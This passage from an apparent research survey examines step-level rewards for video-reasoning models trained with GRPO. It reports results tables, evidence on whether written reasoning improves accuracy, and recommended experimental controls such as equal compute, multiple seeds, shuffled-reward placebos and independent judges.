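The weight $w$ is 0 for ordinary GRPO and 0.5 for the full version. The grounding reward measures how well each step's box and time match those of a reference step. The order reward matches the steps to a reference chain by meaning and position and subtracts a penalty when the model reverses two steps that depend on each other.

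The necessity reward is computed by deleting each step in turn, along with any later steps that depend on it, and using a frozen copy of the supervised model to measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The reward is the share of steps with a fall above 0.1, minus half the share with a fall of 0.02 or less. If the falls for a four-step chain are 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01, the reward is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

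They also tried giving each step's tokens their own credit, with a weight of 0.3 or 1.0.

| Training | Seeds | Accuracy | Box IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 | 85.1 | 0.679 |
| GRPO, answer and format rewards | 3 | 87.0 ± 0.1 | 0.660 ± 0.006 |
| With all three step-level rewards | 2 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 0.667 ± 0.001 |
| The same, without the necessity reward | 1 | 86.6 | 0.637 |
| All three, with step credit at 0.3 | 1 | 86.7 | 0.658 |
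| All three, with step credit at 1.0 | 1 | 84.2 | 0.607 |

Combining the three rewards didn't improve accuracy, and box IoU changed by about as much as it varied between seeds. At a step-credit weight of 1.0, training became unstable. The training reward fell, the KL divergence from the starting model rose tenfold, and the gradients stayed at their limit. This run ended with the lowest accuracy and the worst boxes in the table.

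Two runs of ordinary GRPO with different seeds differed by 0.015 in box IoU, almost as much as the 0.017 gain from step-level rewards with the first seed. On its own, that gain would have looked like a clear success, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.021, but the interval for the difference between the two ordinary runs was equally narrow. These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for how much a result would change if training ran again.

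A small benefit is still possible, since the study covers only two or three seeds and 1,000 updates on a small model. There may also have been little to gain, because the supervised model already placed its boxes better than any of the GRPO runs. No model in the CLEVRER citation test was trained with these rewards, so it is still unknown whether the rewards make answers depend more on the cited evidence.

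### Whether the written reasoning helps

A step-level reward can improve answers only if the reasoning affects them. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the model's accuracy when it reasons first with its accuracy when it answers directly.

*VideoAuto-R1* makes this comparison for three earlier models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning. The table shows the direct score followed by the score with reasoning. Charades-STA tests whether a model can find when an event happens in a video.

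| Model | VideoMME | LongVideoBench | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 64.6 → 64.3 | 59.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 65.4 | 51.4 → 52.4 | 42.0 → 34.9 |
| Time-R1 | 65.9 → 63.8 | 60.0 → 58.3 | 65.1 → 64.7 | 53.0 → 54.1 | 56.6 → 58.8 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 65.7 → 63.9 | 60.1 → 58.2 | 65.6 → 65.4 | 52.3 → 55.7 | 58.5 → 59.9 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy for all three models on VideoMME, LongVideoBench and MMVU, by up to 2.1 points. It helped all three on VideoMMMU, which is based on instructional videos. It helped mostly on mathematics and physics problems that needed several steps of calculation. Video-R1 averaged 386 tokens per response with reasoning and 18 without it.

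These models had learned to reason before answering, so their direct answers might be worse than those of a model trained to answer directly. The researchers therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways on the same data.

| Training | Tokens per response | VideoMME | MMVU | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 3 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 54.7 | 52.9 |
| Supervised, direct answers | 2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
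| GRPO, direct answers | 3 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 58.8 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 149 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| VideoAuto-R1 | 44 | 67.3 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 60.0 |

With GRPO, reasoning added between 0.1 and 2.0 points. But a model trained with supervision to answer directly did just as well on VideoMMMU, where reasoning had seemed most useful, and its responses averaged about two tokens.

VideoAuto-R1, the model in the last row, answers, reasons and then answers again. The first answer earns 0.9 if correct and the final one 1.1. The model can write a set phrase in place of an uncertain first answer, which earns an extra 0.3 if the final answer is correct. Guessing earns more on average than writing the phrase whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than a third of the final answer's. In use, the model stops after its first answer if its confidence in that answer is high enough.

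Scoring both the first and final answers allows a comparison within a single response. The final answer was 4.1 points more accurate than the first on VideoMMMU, but at most 0.8 points more on the other four benchmarks. The VideoMMMU gain may be somewhat inflated, because a first answer that contains only the set phrase presumably counts as wrong.

*Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers, short reasoning and the long reasoning of Video-R1. The averages below come from the published scores on nine benchmarks.

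| Model | Direct | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 49.7 | 45.2 | – |
| The same, after GRPO | 51.8 | 52.0 | – |
| Video-R1 | – | – | 50.9 |

As in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the choice of baseline changes how large the gain appears. The GRPO model with short reasoning scored 6.7 points higher than the untrained model when both reasoned, but only 2.2 points higher than the untrained model's direct answers. Reasoning had lowered the untrained model's score by 4.5 points, so most of the 6.7-point gain comes from recovering this loss.

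After GRPO, short reasoning and direct answers performed almost equally well, with short reasoning better on six benchmarks and worse on three. Video-R1's long reasoning took about 25 times as long to run as a direct answer and seven times as long as short reasoning. More frames were a better use of the computation. When Zhong and colleagues compressed each frame so that the model could take 96 instead of 16, its average score rose from 52.0 to 54.3.

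Larger, newer models may benefit more from reasoning. On *Video-MME-v2* (2026), reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B by 3.8 points without subtitles and 5.8 points with them. But it lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.6 points without subtitles, and that of KimiVL-16B by 3.3 points with or without them. Because the gain depends on the model and the benchmark, a team should measure it before adding step-level scores. If reasoning doesn't raise accuracy on a benchmark, better reasoning probably won't either, though it may still be useful to people who read it.

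### Controls for a claim about a step-level reward

To show that a step-level reward improved a model, a team first needs to compare the model with one trained on the answer reward alone, from the same checkpoint and with the same data, prompt and group size. Comparing it with the base model isn't enough, because that difference also includes the effects of the cold start and the answer reward.

The answer-only run should also get as much compute as the run with step-level rewards. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy needed about 4 GPU-hours to train with step-level rewards and 2.8 without them. With equal compute, the answer-only run could therefore train for about 1,430 updates instead of 1,000.

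Both versions need several seeds. Suppose the final score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two averages of three seeds then has a standard error of $1.5\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3}$, or about 1.2 points. Even with three seeds per version, a gain of 1 point, typical of the step-level rewards in the video experiments, could easily be due to seed variation.

Another control keeps the step-level reward but replaces its scores with random ones. Training on random rewards sometimes raises benchmark accuracy a lot, even though they don't depend on the response and so should teach the model nothing on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared on a newer benchmark and on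 other model families. Possible explanations include benchmark questions in the model's earlier training data and a side effect of clipping.

The control has to use the same starting model as the main experiment. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one language model learned from the same responses with the same random rewards and got different results.

Shuffled scores are usually a better control than random ones because they keep the same range and distribution. The right way to shuffle depends on how the trainer uses the scores. If it averages them over a rollout, as *Video-CoM* and *ProcessThinker* do, shuffling them within a rollout doesn't change the reward, so the team should swap the averages between rollouts in the same group. If there is a correctness gate, the team should swap them only among correct rollouts. If each step gets its own credit, shuffling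 the scores within a rollout tests whether it matters which step gets which score.

Shuffling scores can also change too few of them to be a good test. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that shuffling a judge's step scores changed only 26% of them, because many were identical, while shuffling another method's scores changed 90%. If a shuffle changes few scores, getting similar results with and without it is weak evidence that the scores are useless.

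*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows why such placebos matter. The researchers trained text-only agents to learn an extra set of words during reinforcement learning. The agents succeeded on 69.3% of tasks with the correct words, 76.0% with shuffled words and 73.4% with random words. A control with extra updates but no extra words reached only 48.9%. Without the placebos, the researchers could easily have attributed the gain to the content of the words, when it came from the additional training target. The words were a training target, not a reward, so the numbers don't carry over to step-level rewards, but the same design can be used to test those rewards.

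The judges of the finished models should have had no part in training them, as the sarcasm experiment showed. Even judges from different model families can share a weakness, so people should also check a sample of responses. With 200 responses per model, the standard error of a proportion near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change in how often the observations are true.

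These controls take little compute for small models. A full set could consist of an answer-only run, an equal-compute answer-only run, a run with the step-level reward and a run with shuffled scores, each with three seeds. At the training times Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report, those twelve runs would take about 44 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation.
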